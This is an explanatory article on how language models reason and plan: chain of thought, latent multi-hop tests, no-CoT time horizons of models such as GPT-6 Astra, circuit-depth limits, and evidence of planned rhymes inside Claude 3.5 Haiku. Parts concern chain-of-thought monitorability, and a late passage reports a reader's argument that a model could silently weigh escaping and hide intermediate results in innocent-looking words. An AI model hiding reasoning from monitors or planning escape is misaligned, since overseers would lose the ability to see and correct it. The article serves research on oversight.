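# Multi-step reasoning and planning in language models

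## What reasoning, top-level reasoning and planning mean

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and can write an answer, a computer program or a mathematical proof by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Multi-step reasoning is the process by which such a model reaches a conclusion through a chain of intermediate results. Planning is narrower and means choosing what to do by working out where the available actions lead and comparing the outcomes before committing to one. Language models clearly reason in this sense. Researchers still disagree about how far they also plan, partly because they use both words loosely, and partly because a good answer can look the same whether or not the model considered alternatives.

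### How a model writes

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The network computes P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability distribution for token i given all the tokens before it. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. Each run of the network is called a forward pass.

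Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass the input through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A forward pass, which is one run through the layers, therefore has a fixed number of serial steps (steps that have to wait for one another), however hard the question is. Amii's *Chain of Thought Explained* (2026), an introduction from a Canadian research institute, contrasts 5+5 with 5*(67+99)/700+4/5. The second calculation needs more work, but a model that has to answer straight away has the same number of layers for both.

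A model can get around this by writing intermediate text, usually called chain of thought, before it answers. Each extra token adds another forward pass, and so more computation. The text also serves as memory, as pen and paper do for someone multiplying two long numbers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces how information moves through a transformer. Within a forward pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. A result computed near the top can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it down as a token, which the next pass takes as input.

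Researchers have observed models using this memory. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what happens inside models as they reason, describes the "iteration heads" that Cabannes and colleagues found in 2024. These components attend to the model's own earlier tokens. In a counting task, one of them attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". The survey also reports an analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and colleagues, which found that writing out reasoning helps a lot in mathematics and symbolic logic, but helps little or even hurts elsewhere. This is roughly what one would expect if the text works as scratch paper.

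A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) complains that the industry has made these chains of thought sound exotic when "they really are just text". In OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS models, one special marker starts the chain of thought and another starts the final answer, and ordinary software sorts the two into separate streams. A line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", sets the reasoning effort.

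The training uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward, on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematical problem, for example, writing out its reasoning and then a final answer in a set format. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple version in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The training then adjusts the network to make text like the rewarded attempts more probable. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. Its developers first built a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they decided against using a second neural network as a judge because the model might learn to exploit the judge's flaws and because training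 the judge would add complexity. The responses grew longer during training, and at one stage the model broke off to re-examine its own working, which its developers called an "aha moment". For R1 itself, they added some example chains of thought at the start and a reward for sticking to one language. The other rewards concerned only the answer and its format, and *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reasoning in between was not graded. Training of this kind therefore reinforces whatever writing tends to lead to right answers, whether or not it involves planning.

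### Reasoning and its top level

Pan and colleagues define multi-step reasoning as drawing conclusions through a sequence of steps "where each step builds on the previous one". For example, a model might work out who directed a film, then which country that director comes from, then the capital of that country. Each inference after the first depends on the one before it, so a mistake about the director carries through to the later steps. Listing five facts about Paris doesn't meet the definition, because no fact is inferred from another.

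Pan and colleagues call reasoning explicit when the model writes down its steps. They call it implicit when the steps happen in the network's activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and the model writes only the answer. The number of layers limits how long a chain of implicit steps can be.

"Top-level reasoning" has no fixed definition. Here it means the outermost level of reasoning on a task, where the model chooses the next subproblem and decides what its result means for the goal. For example, if a model is trying to prove a statement about all whole numbers, deciding to try induction is top-level reasoning. So is concluding, after the first case fails, that the statement must need an extra condition. The algebra used to check the first case is one level down.

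*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) describes a system that comes close to implementing this definition. A "high-level planner" receives the problem and the steps completed so far. It may output only a label for the kind of reasoning needed and a subgoal of at most thirty words, or the word DONE. A "low-level executor" then works out that subgoal and must not start on any later one. The planner chooses from twelve labels, including Calculation, Verification and Backtracking. "Planning" is only one of these labels, and the name "planner" slightly overstates what the whole component does. Its instructions ask for one next subgoal and never for several candidates to compare, so it could in principle always choose the subgoal that looks best at the moment.

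An older, related idea comes from work on agents, which are systems that put a language model in a loop with an environment, such as a website or a robot. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general scheme for agents, called CoALA. An agent in this scheme has a working memory for its current goals, observations and intermediate results, and a long-term memory for past episodes, facts and skills. Some of its actions affect the outside world. Its internal actions are retrieval, which brings information from long-term memory into working memory; learning, which writes to long-term memory; and reasoning, which reads working memory and writes new information back into it. A decision procedure chooses among all these actions, and the paper describes it as "effectively the top-level or 'main' agent program".

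In each cycle, the decision procedure proposes one or more actions, assigns each a value, and selects one, or rejects them all and proposes again. It then executes the chosen action, observes the result, and starts the next cycle. Few of the early agents did all of this. ReAct reasons once and then proposes a single action, without comparing it to alternatives. SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, scores a fixed set of 551 skills, such as "find the apple", rather than proposing actions of its own. Tree of Thoughts, a system for puzzles and writing tasks, proposes, evaluates and selects.

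In CoALA, the top level is program code that forms a scaffold around the model and calls on the model's reasoning. The working definition of top-level reasoning used here also allows the outermost deliberation to be a few sentences in the model's own chain of thought, as it often is in reasoning models.

The "Translucent Thoughts" hypotheses, which Fabien Roger put forward in 2023, rest on a different contrast, between reasoning written out as text and computation inside the network. They are that the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will have language models at their core, that a single forward pass will not be enough to find an effective plan for defeating humanity, and that the models will handle complex tasks by writing English. Roger gave about a 20% chance that the hypotheses are all true, assuming such systems arrive before 2030. The argument is that writing allows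 many more serial steps of computation than a single pass. Roger expected these models to have fewer than 2,000 layers, and a pass allows about one serial step per layer. Writing multiplies that number by the number of tokens. Even if only one token in ten is useful, 4,000 written tokens give 400 times as many serial steps as a single pass.

The guess about English has held up fairly well so far. Korbak and colleagues, including Roger, argued in 2025 that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. They did not claim that all the relevant reasoning appears in the text. In 2026 OpenAI still found models' written reasoning generally interpretable, but warned that this might not last. "Latent reasoning" designs, for example, could change this because they carry long chains of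 computation forward as numbers and need not put any of them into words.

Roger distinguishes computations by where they happen, while "top-level" describes what a computation is for. A model can therefore write out routine work that isn't top-level, such as long division, and a top-level decision can rest on a judgement that the network formed in one pass and never explained.

### A delivery problem worked three ways

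A van is at a depot on a straight road, with three parcels to deliver. The mill is 5 minutes west of the depot, the school is 4 minutes east, and the farm is 14 minutes east. The van may finish anywhere, and the dispatcher wants the last parcel delivered as early as possible.

Suppose the dispatcher gives a model the list "mill, school, farm" and has it direct the van. The model must name the stops in order and keep track of where the van is and which parcels are left. This is state tracking, and the model can make mistakes over a long list, but someone else made every choice before it began.

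Next the dispatcher asks how long the route school, mill, farm would take. The van reaches the school after 4 minutes and is then 4 minutes east of the depot, so the mill is 9 minutes away. The mill to the farm takes 5 + 14 = 19 minutes, for a total of 32 minutes. This is multi-step reasoning, since each leg depends on where the last one ended. It also simulates a possible future, but doesn't compare it with any other.

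Then the dispatcher asks which route is best. Three stops allow six orders, and the minutes run up as follows.

| Route | After one stop | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, mill, farm | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| School, farm, mill | 4 | 14 | 33 |
| Mill, school, farm | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| Mill, farm, school | 5 | 24 | 34 |
| Farm, school, mill | 14 | 24 | 33 |
| Farm, mill, school | 14 | 33 | 42 |

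The best route starts at the mill and takes 24 minutes. A driver who always heads for the nearest remaining stop starts at the school instead and takes 32. That driver is making greedy (or myopic) choices, each the best for now without regard to what follows. Looking two stops ahead does not cure the problem, because the quickest pair of deliveries is school and then mill, at 13 minutes, with the best route a minute behind. Only a driver who looks all three stops ahead sees that the mill should come first. (One formal argument about language models has it that their step-by-step reasoning is greedy in just this way.)

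### The parts of planning

Planning research has standard terms for the contents of that table. A state is a description of the situation, here the van's position and the parcels still on board. An action changes one state into another. It has preconditions, such as the mill's parcel being in the van, and effects, such as the parcel being gone and the van being at the mill. A goal is a condition on states, in this case an empty van. This way of describing problems goes back to STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and a classical planner is a conventional program that takes such a description and searches for a plan.

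The alternatives form a search tree, with the starting state as the root, each possible action as a branch, and the six finished routes as the leaves. Lookahead means simulating an action's consequences before choosing it, and its depth is the number of steps simulated. Value backup then uses the values of later states to evaluate the earlier choices that lead to them. If the van goes to the school first, the drive there takes 4 minutes and the best way of finishing takes 28 more, for a total of 32. Going to the mill first takes 5 minutes and leaves 19, for a total of 24. Going to the farm first takes 14 minutes and also leaves 19, for a total of 33. The first stop can now be chosen by comparing these three totals, and the mill has the lowest.

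*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of a standard reinforcement learning textbook, includes a small experiment that shows how much backup helps. An agent wanders through a maze of 47 cells and gets a reward only at the exit. The first time it gets out, it learns only the value of the last step. An agent that never plans extends this knowledge backward by one step per attempt, and needs about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal path. Another agent replays 50 remembered moves in simulation for every real one, which spreads the value of the exit back through the maze, so it needs only about three attempts.

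The same chapter defines planning as any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy, though it notes that the word has different meanings in different fields. A model here is anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. (A language model can serve as this kind of model, but the two terms are not the same.) This definition is broader than comparing possible futures before a choice, because a system could do all its planning during training and then act by something like reflex. A good move from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network looked ahead when it chose the move.

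### Having a plan, stating it, carrying it out, searching for it

People say that a model "planned" when they see any of several different things. A system has a plan if something in it determines the later steps before they happen. If a model is routing a van, for example, the route might be in a file, in the model's text, or perhaps in activations that nobody has decoded. Stating a plan only means writing one down. A model can write "mill, then school, then farm" and still send the van to the school first, and it can write a tidy rationale for a choice it had in effect already made.

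The model carried out a plan when it followed the dispatcher's list. This mainly requires accurate state tracking, which can be hard by stop 400. Searching for a plan means generating alternatives, comparing them systematically, and returning to earlier choices when one fails. A system can search for a plan without carrying it out, as route-finding software does when it only outputs a route.

Treating these as one ability makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model finds the best route for delivering 400 parcels but loses track of the van near the end. A test that counts only completed rounds will give it the same score as a model that never found a route. It is just as easy to credit a model with working out a route when it didn't, since a model that completes a round perfectly may have been given the route or may remember it from its training data.

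### Where the search happens

Software outside the model can run the search. In Tree of Thoughts, an ordinary program keeps a tree of partial solutions and calls the model to suggest continuations and to judge them. The program decides which branch to pursue and when to return to an earlier one. RAP, a similar system, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and spends more effort on the branches that have done well. Sumers and colleagues recommended tree search in code to counter the short-sightedness of writing one token at a time.

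In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested this arrangement and then one without the outside program. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on written records of chess and three other board games until it could keep track of the board, list the legal moves and estimate each move's chance of winning. In what they call external search, a program runs the tree search and queries the model about each position. If the model's reply breaks the required format, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it from then on. The program and model together reached grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, whereas traditional chess engines may consider millions.

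For their other method, Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write out the search tree in one reply, including the moves, the resulting positions, the values at the leaves and the backup to the root. The trees in the training data were one to three moves deep and two to five moves wide. The model played steadily better as its search budget grew. In one position they show, the model's immediate estimate favoured a move to d6, but a written search found that the only winning move was a capture on g6. They call this method "internal search", which can be confusing because the search takes place in the text the model writes, not within a forward pass.

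A long chain of thought is not necessarily a search. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) distinguishes a single chain, in which the model takes one step after another, from more elaborate control that can go back and try a different step. "The school is nearest, so start there" belongs to a single chain, whereas "School first takes 32 minutes; mill first takes 24; start at the mill" is a small search because it compares two options before choosing one.

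The hardest case to settle is whether a model also searches inside the network, without writing out any steps. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through trees. It works backward from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer, and uses spare tokens to store several partial paths at once. When this is not enough, it looks one step ahead. So a forward pass can carry out something like search, at least in a small network that does a single task, and within the limits of the network's depth. This does not show that a large general-purpose model does the same when asked to plan a delivery round.

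Sometimes no search is necessary. On a straight road with stops on both sides of the depot, the quickest route goes to the nearer end first and then back across to the other end. If the ends are at distances 5 and 14 from the depot, the total is 5 + 5 + 14 = 24. Ten stops can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but the rule needs only one comparison, between the distances to the two ends. A model that knows the rule can state and carry out perfect routes of any length without simulating alternatives. The rule can fail if a stop is moved to a side road, while a model that compares routes only has to use the new distances.

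## Answering chained questions without writing anything down

Researchers measure how much a model can work out inside the network by asking it questions that take several steps and letting it write only the answer. One such question is "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call each lookup a hop, and the result that connects two hops, here the number 86, a bridge. The question doesn't contain the bridge, and the model isn't allowed to write it down. If the model takes both hops, the number must be represented somewhere in its activations.

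### Why the first answer has to come early

A transformer stores learned facts in its layers, and a forward pass goes through the layers once, from bottom to top. Suppose a 40-layer network has computed Tesla's age at death, 86, by layer 20. It can go on to radon only if some layer above the twentieth can turn 86 into radon. If the network learned to do that only in layers 5 to 15, the number arrives too late, and the network fails on the combined question even though it can answer each part separately. Writing "86" solves the problem because the next pass starts with that number at the bottom layer.

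Some experiments fit this account. Researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, and the models then did better on chained questions (reviewed by Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in *Layer-Order Inversion*). *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models reliably combine two facts they know when the second hop stays within the range of their training data, but fail when it falls outside.

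Liu and colleagues found that the bridge doesn't always become readable before the answer. They gave questions of up to four hops to two fairly small models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and used Patchscopes to see which people, places and things they could read out of each layer. Patchscopes copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model put it into words. With two hops, the bridge appeared in lower layers than the answer, as expected. With four hops, the order often reversed. In Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge only at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues compare this early signal to intuition. They think the early layers recall many associated facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and later layers pick one out.

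A correct answer to a chained question is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the chain. The models also got many of these questions wrong. Even when Llama 3 could supply each fact separately, it correctly answered only 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop ones.

### Greenblatt's test

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to exclude such shortcuts. ("Latent" means without written steps, and "CoT" is chain of thought.) According to work by Balesni and colleagues that Greenblatt cites, earlier tests had both overstated and understated models' ability to combine facts. Models sometimes succeeded on questions about real facts through memorised associations. When researchers used further training to teach them invented facts, the models were much worse at combining two of these than at combining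 two facts from their original training.

Greenblatt used real facts but linked them through arbitrary numbers. The first hop yields a whole number, such as an atomic number, someone's age at death or a state's seats in the US House of Representatives. The second uses that number to look up something unrelated: an element, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus the number. A third hop might ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla's age at death together with radon, the element with that atomic number. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt left out phrases like "17th US president" because that label for Andrew Johnson is so common that a model hardly needs a separate lookup.

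GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

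These scores are with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added after each question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. The filler contains no information, but the network processes every input token and so has more places to compute in parallel. Filler does not add layers, and unlike chain of thought, it cannot carry a result back to the bottom layer.

The difference between parallel and serial work also shows up in two questions that Leo Gao posed in January 2023, predicting that models would still be unable to answer them. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. A network can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The other question adds Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube and asks which element has that atomic number, so the network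 has to compute the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did. On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 7.3% when it had to turn the sum into an element, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89% to 36%.

Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three hops and got over 75% on four. Much smaller models do poorly even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about one of the birth years. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of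 training text, reached about 50%, and lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

This ability would also help a model that does write out its reasoning. If the model can take two hops per written step, it can in principle take twice as many hops in a chain of thought of the same length.

### From hops to minutes

Counting hops can measure the difficulty of chained facts, but not of a chess puzzle or a piece of code. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) therefore measured difficulty by how long a person needs to complete the task. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, their summary of the paper "Think Fast", describes tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and other areas. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept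 the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

For some questions the researchers had measured human times, with calculator, paper and pencil allowed. For others they ran small trials, and for the rest they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the time. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·ln t + b))

Here t is the human time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are the numbers to fit. Longer questions are harder, so a is negative. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) is one half. A model with a three-minute horizon therefore gets about half of the questions that take people three minutes, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

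GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour. Across the models since 2019, the horizon doubled every 373 days, also with a wide interval (167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's older model o3-mini needed to solve a question. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. Time horizons for agents that use tools and write out their reasoning have grown about twice as fast. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues infer that most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

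Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone. It may also be too low, because reasoning models do not usually answer immediately. Extending the trend gave a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

### GPT-6 Astra outruns the forecast

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the figure projected for 2028 in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to "Think Fast", estimates that the model's time horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At the earlier rate of doubling, going from 3 minutes to that probable range would have taken two to four years, but GPT-5.5, the best model in the "Think Fast" data, was only a few months old.

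The estimate is uncertain because the questions had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in this run, and few of the others contained long problems. The curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes, but it was so flat that this was largely extrapolation. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Other assumptions about the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of their problems gave median estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave 9 minutes.

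The question length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is steadier, at about 1 minute on the real benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with the imaginary ones added. Because success declines so slowly as questions get longer, a model with a 50% horizon of 19 minutes is reliable only on questions that take a person a minute or two.

Newer evidence comes from mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) on 2 December. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that Astra could solve, without written working, problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. No model it had previously tested could solve problems that take them more than about 6 minutes. This result makes it hard to attribute the jump to the imaginary benchmarks.

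Astra might still have seen the test problems during training. Subramani suspected this and wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chained questions, for Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. In one series, every version has the same element as its answer, but the harder versions add steps at the start. The easiest version asks for the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, and then for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in his surname. The harder versions describe Belgrade only as the last national capital down the Danube, then the Danube only as the longest river through Ulm, and then Ulm only as Einstein's birthplace.

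| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of them needs a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as one would expect if it goes through most of the steps. If it had memorised the final answer, a longer chain should not make it less accurate.

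### What theory says about a fixed number of layers

Computer scientists had reasons to expect limits of this kind before anyone measured them. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* recounts how William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used circuit complexity to analyse transformers that must answer immediately. Circuit complexity is the study of networks of simple operations, called gates, and of how many gates must run one after another, which is the circuit's depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that these transformers can only solve problems in a particular class, which corresponds to shallow circuits. Many fairly simple mathematical problems, such as solving systems of linear equations, probably lie outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

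Writing intermediate steps lifts the limit. In 2019 Pablo Barceló and two colleagues showed, under unrealistic assumptions, that an idealised transformer that keeps taking its own output as input can compute anything a computer can. In May 2023 a group at Peking University identified mathematical problems that should be impossible for a transformer that answers immediately, and showed that a transformer can solve them with intermediate steps. That October, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that writing steps adds little power until the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, and that many problems need far more.

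These theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer. They do not rule out a correct answer to any particular question, and for the Tesla question, writing down "86" is enough. The negative results show that no transformer of this kind solves every case of a problem, but one may still solve many cases. Training may never find the weights that the positive results prove exist.

Planning is probably one of the problems that need deep circuits. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, which are planning problems where actions can have random outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve these problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much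 planning in one forward pass.

A network with limited depth could still make small plans. Limited depth restricts how long a chain of dependent steps can be, but not how many short chains the network can work through in parallel. A network could in principle calculate the times for all six routes in the three-stop delivery problem at once and then compare them. This approach is infeasible for ten stops, which allow millions of routes.

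### Counting the serial steps

To get a figure for actual models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. They measure this length in elementary operations because "layer" is a loose term. Adding two numbers takes one step. Adding four takes two, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. A network's opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a giant table of all possible answers would count as a shallow circuit.

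Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so the published figures are upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Context length has little effect. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

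These figures are much larger than the rough count of one serial step per layer because each layer contains many elementary operations. A formula from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this visible. It gives the depth of a standard transformer as roughly

number of layers × (4·log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

where D is the number of values that represent each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, D = 8,192 and T = 131,072 has 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 steps, or 86 per layer. Redwood found no openly released model with written reasoning above 17,000, and little growth in recent years. The later paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), spells out which written tokens count as readable. Ordinary training, including reinforcement learning, does not disqualify them, even if it makes the text hard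 to follow. The measure therefore describes what a design permits, and says little about how clearly a given model writes.

Depth alone doesn't easily explain Astra's performance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same block of layers more than once before producing a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Yet GPT-4 answered under a tenth of Greenblatt's two-hop questions.

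Subramani suspects that looping also matters because it sends activations through the same layers again, which gives the model another opportunity to use facts stored in early layers. If the model retrieves Tesla's age, 86, too late to use the link from 86 to radon on the first pass, it can still use that link on the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also proposes looping to fix failures on two-hop questions. Raschka, however, stresses that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary extra layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect.

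Even a modest increase in depth might help a lot. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough finding from the "Think Fast" experiments that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, taking GPT-5.5's from three minutes to nearly twenty. But OpenAI has not said how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.5, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers. Better training may also account for part of the gain. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models answer better without written reasoning when they are better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help.

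### Hidden planning or fast inference

A model's 20-minute horizon only measures how hard the questions are for people. It doesn't show that the model can make a plan, drop it and make another inside the network, as a person could in 20 minutes. Much of the person's time may go on arithmetic or on checking cases that a network can handle in parallel. Subramani notes that Astra fails chained questions that people who know the relevant facts could answer in under two minutes.

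The results also differ greatly from task to task. Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, 1.5 minutes on sudoku, and 17 seconds on the Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging balls on pegs in few moves. The median was two or three minutes across the 16 benchmarks that had a usable figure of their own. The Tower of London comes closest to a pure test of planning, and it has one of the shortest horizons. Astra still solved 70% of its problems, up from GPT-5.5's 37%, and 78% of chess puzzles, up from 34%. Some of this improvement could come from lookahead inside the network, but it could also come from a trained sense of which move looks right.

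Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes' worth of hidden reasoning might be enough to choose among several visible options, but probably not to make complex long-term plans. A reader of the Astra estimate objected that a person needs only a few minutes to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that a model on a long task can do this repeatedly. Repetition helps less than this suggests, because the hidden chain of steps cannot grow longer than one pass allows unless the model writes an intermediate result in its text. The model might hide that result in innocent-looking words, but Ward and colleagues did not count such reasoning in their estimate.

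Astra's failures are the most direct evidence for fast inference. Its accuracy on the airport question drops from 100% to 20% as three more lookups are added before the same ending. Each added lookup has one right answer and offers no choice, so even a perfect score would have shown a long chain of inference but not planning. Detecting a hidden plan requires a task that offers a real choice and a way to check whether the network has chosen a later step before it writes the earlier ones.

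## Rhymes chosen in advance: plans inside the network

The second line of a rhyming couplet can end on any of several words, and the words before the ending have to lead up to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

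Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" represented in the network before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line, writing something plausible about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

### Finding the planned word

Activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to the word "rabbit" and another to words that end in an "it" sound. They then drew an attribution graph, which maps how the active features influence one another and the next word.

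The researchers traced the graph backward from "rabbit". An important part of the path went through the newline token, the line break that Haiku processes just before starting the second line. There, the sound of "grab it" activated rhyme features, which activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

The graph describes the substitute, so it only suggests what the real network does. The researchers tested this by changing the activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku ended the line with "habit" much more often, in lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, and Haiku wrote a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The injection worked only at the newline.

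The planned ending also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons, and these helped produce the word "like", three words before "rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line on an injected word 70% of the time. For example, Haiku originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

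Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may sometimes choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, so the couplet shows that this mechanism exists but not how common it is.

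Haiku had a plan in the carrot couplet, but it is less clear that it compared possible futures to arrive at one. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, and Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering several possibilities. But Haiku could have ended on "rabbit" simply because it goes better with "carrot". They did not find a rough version of the line for each ending, or any sign that the network compared two versions.

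### Mixed results in other models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it removed that word and changed both the next word and something in between. No feature passed this test. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the rhyme combined with the theme of compulsion ("had to grab"). Gemma had improvised, which is what Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to do.

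The same small model met the criteria for planning on some programming tasks. One task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. When the model was about to open the first bracket of this formula, a feature for the "2" in (n+2) was already active. With this feature suppressed, the model instead wrote a recursive function that failed the tests. On similar tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

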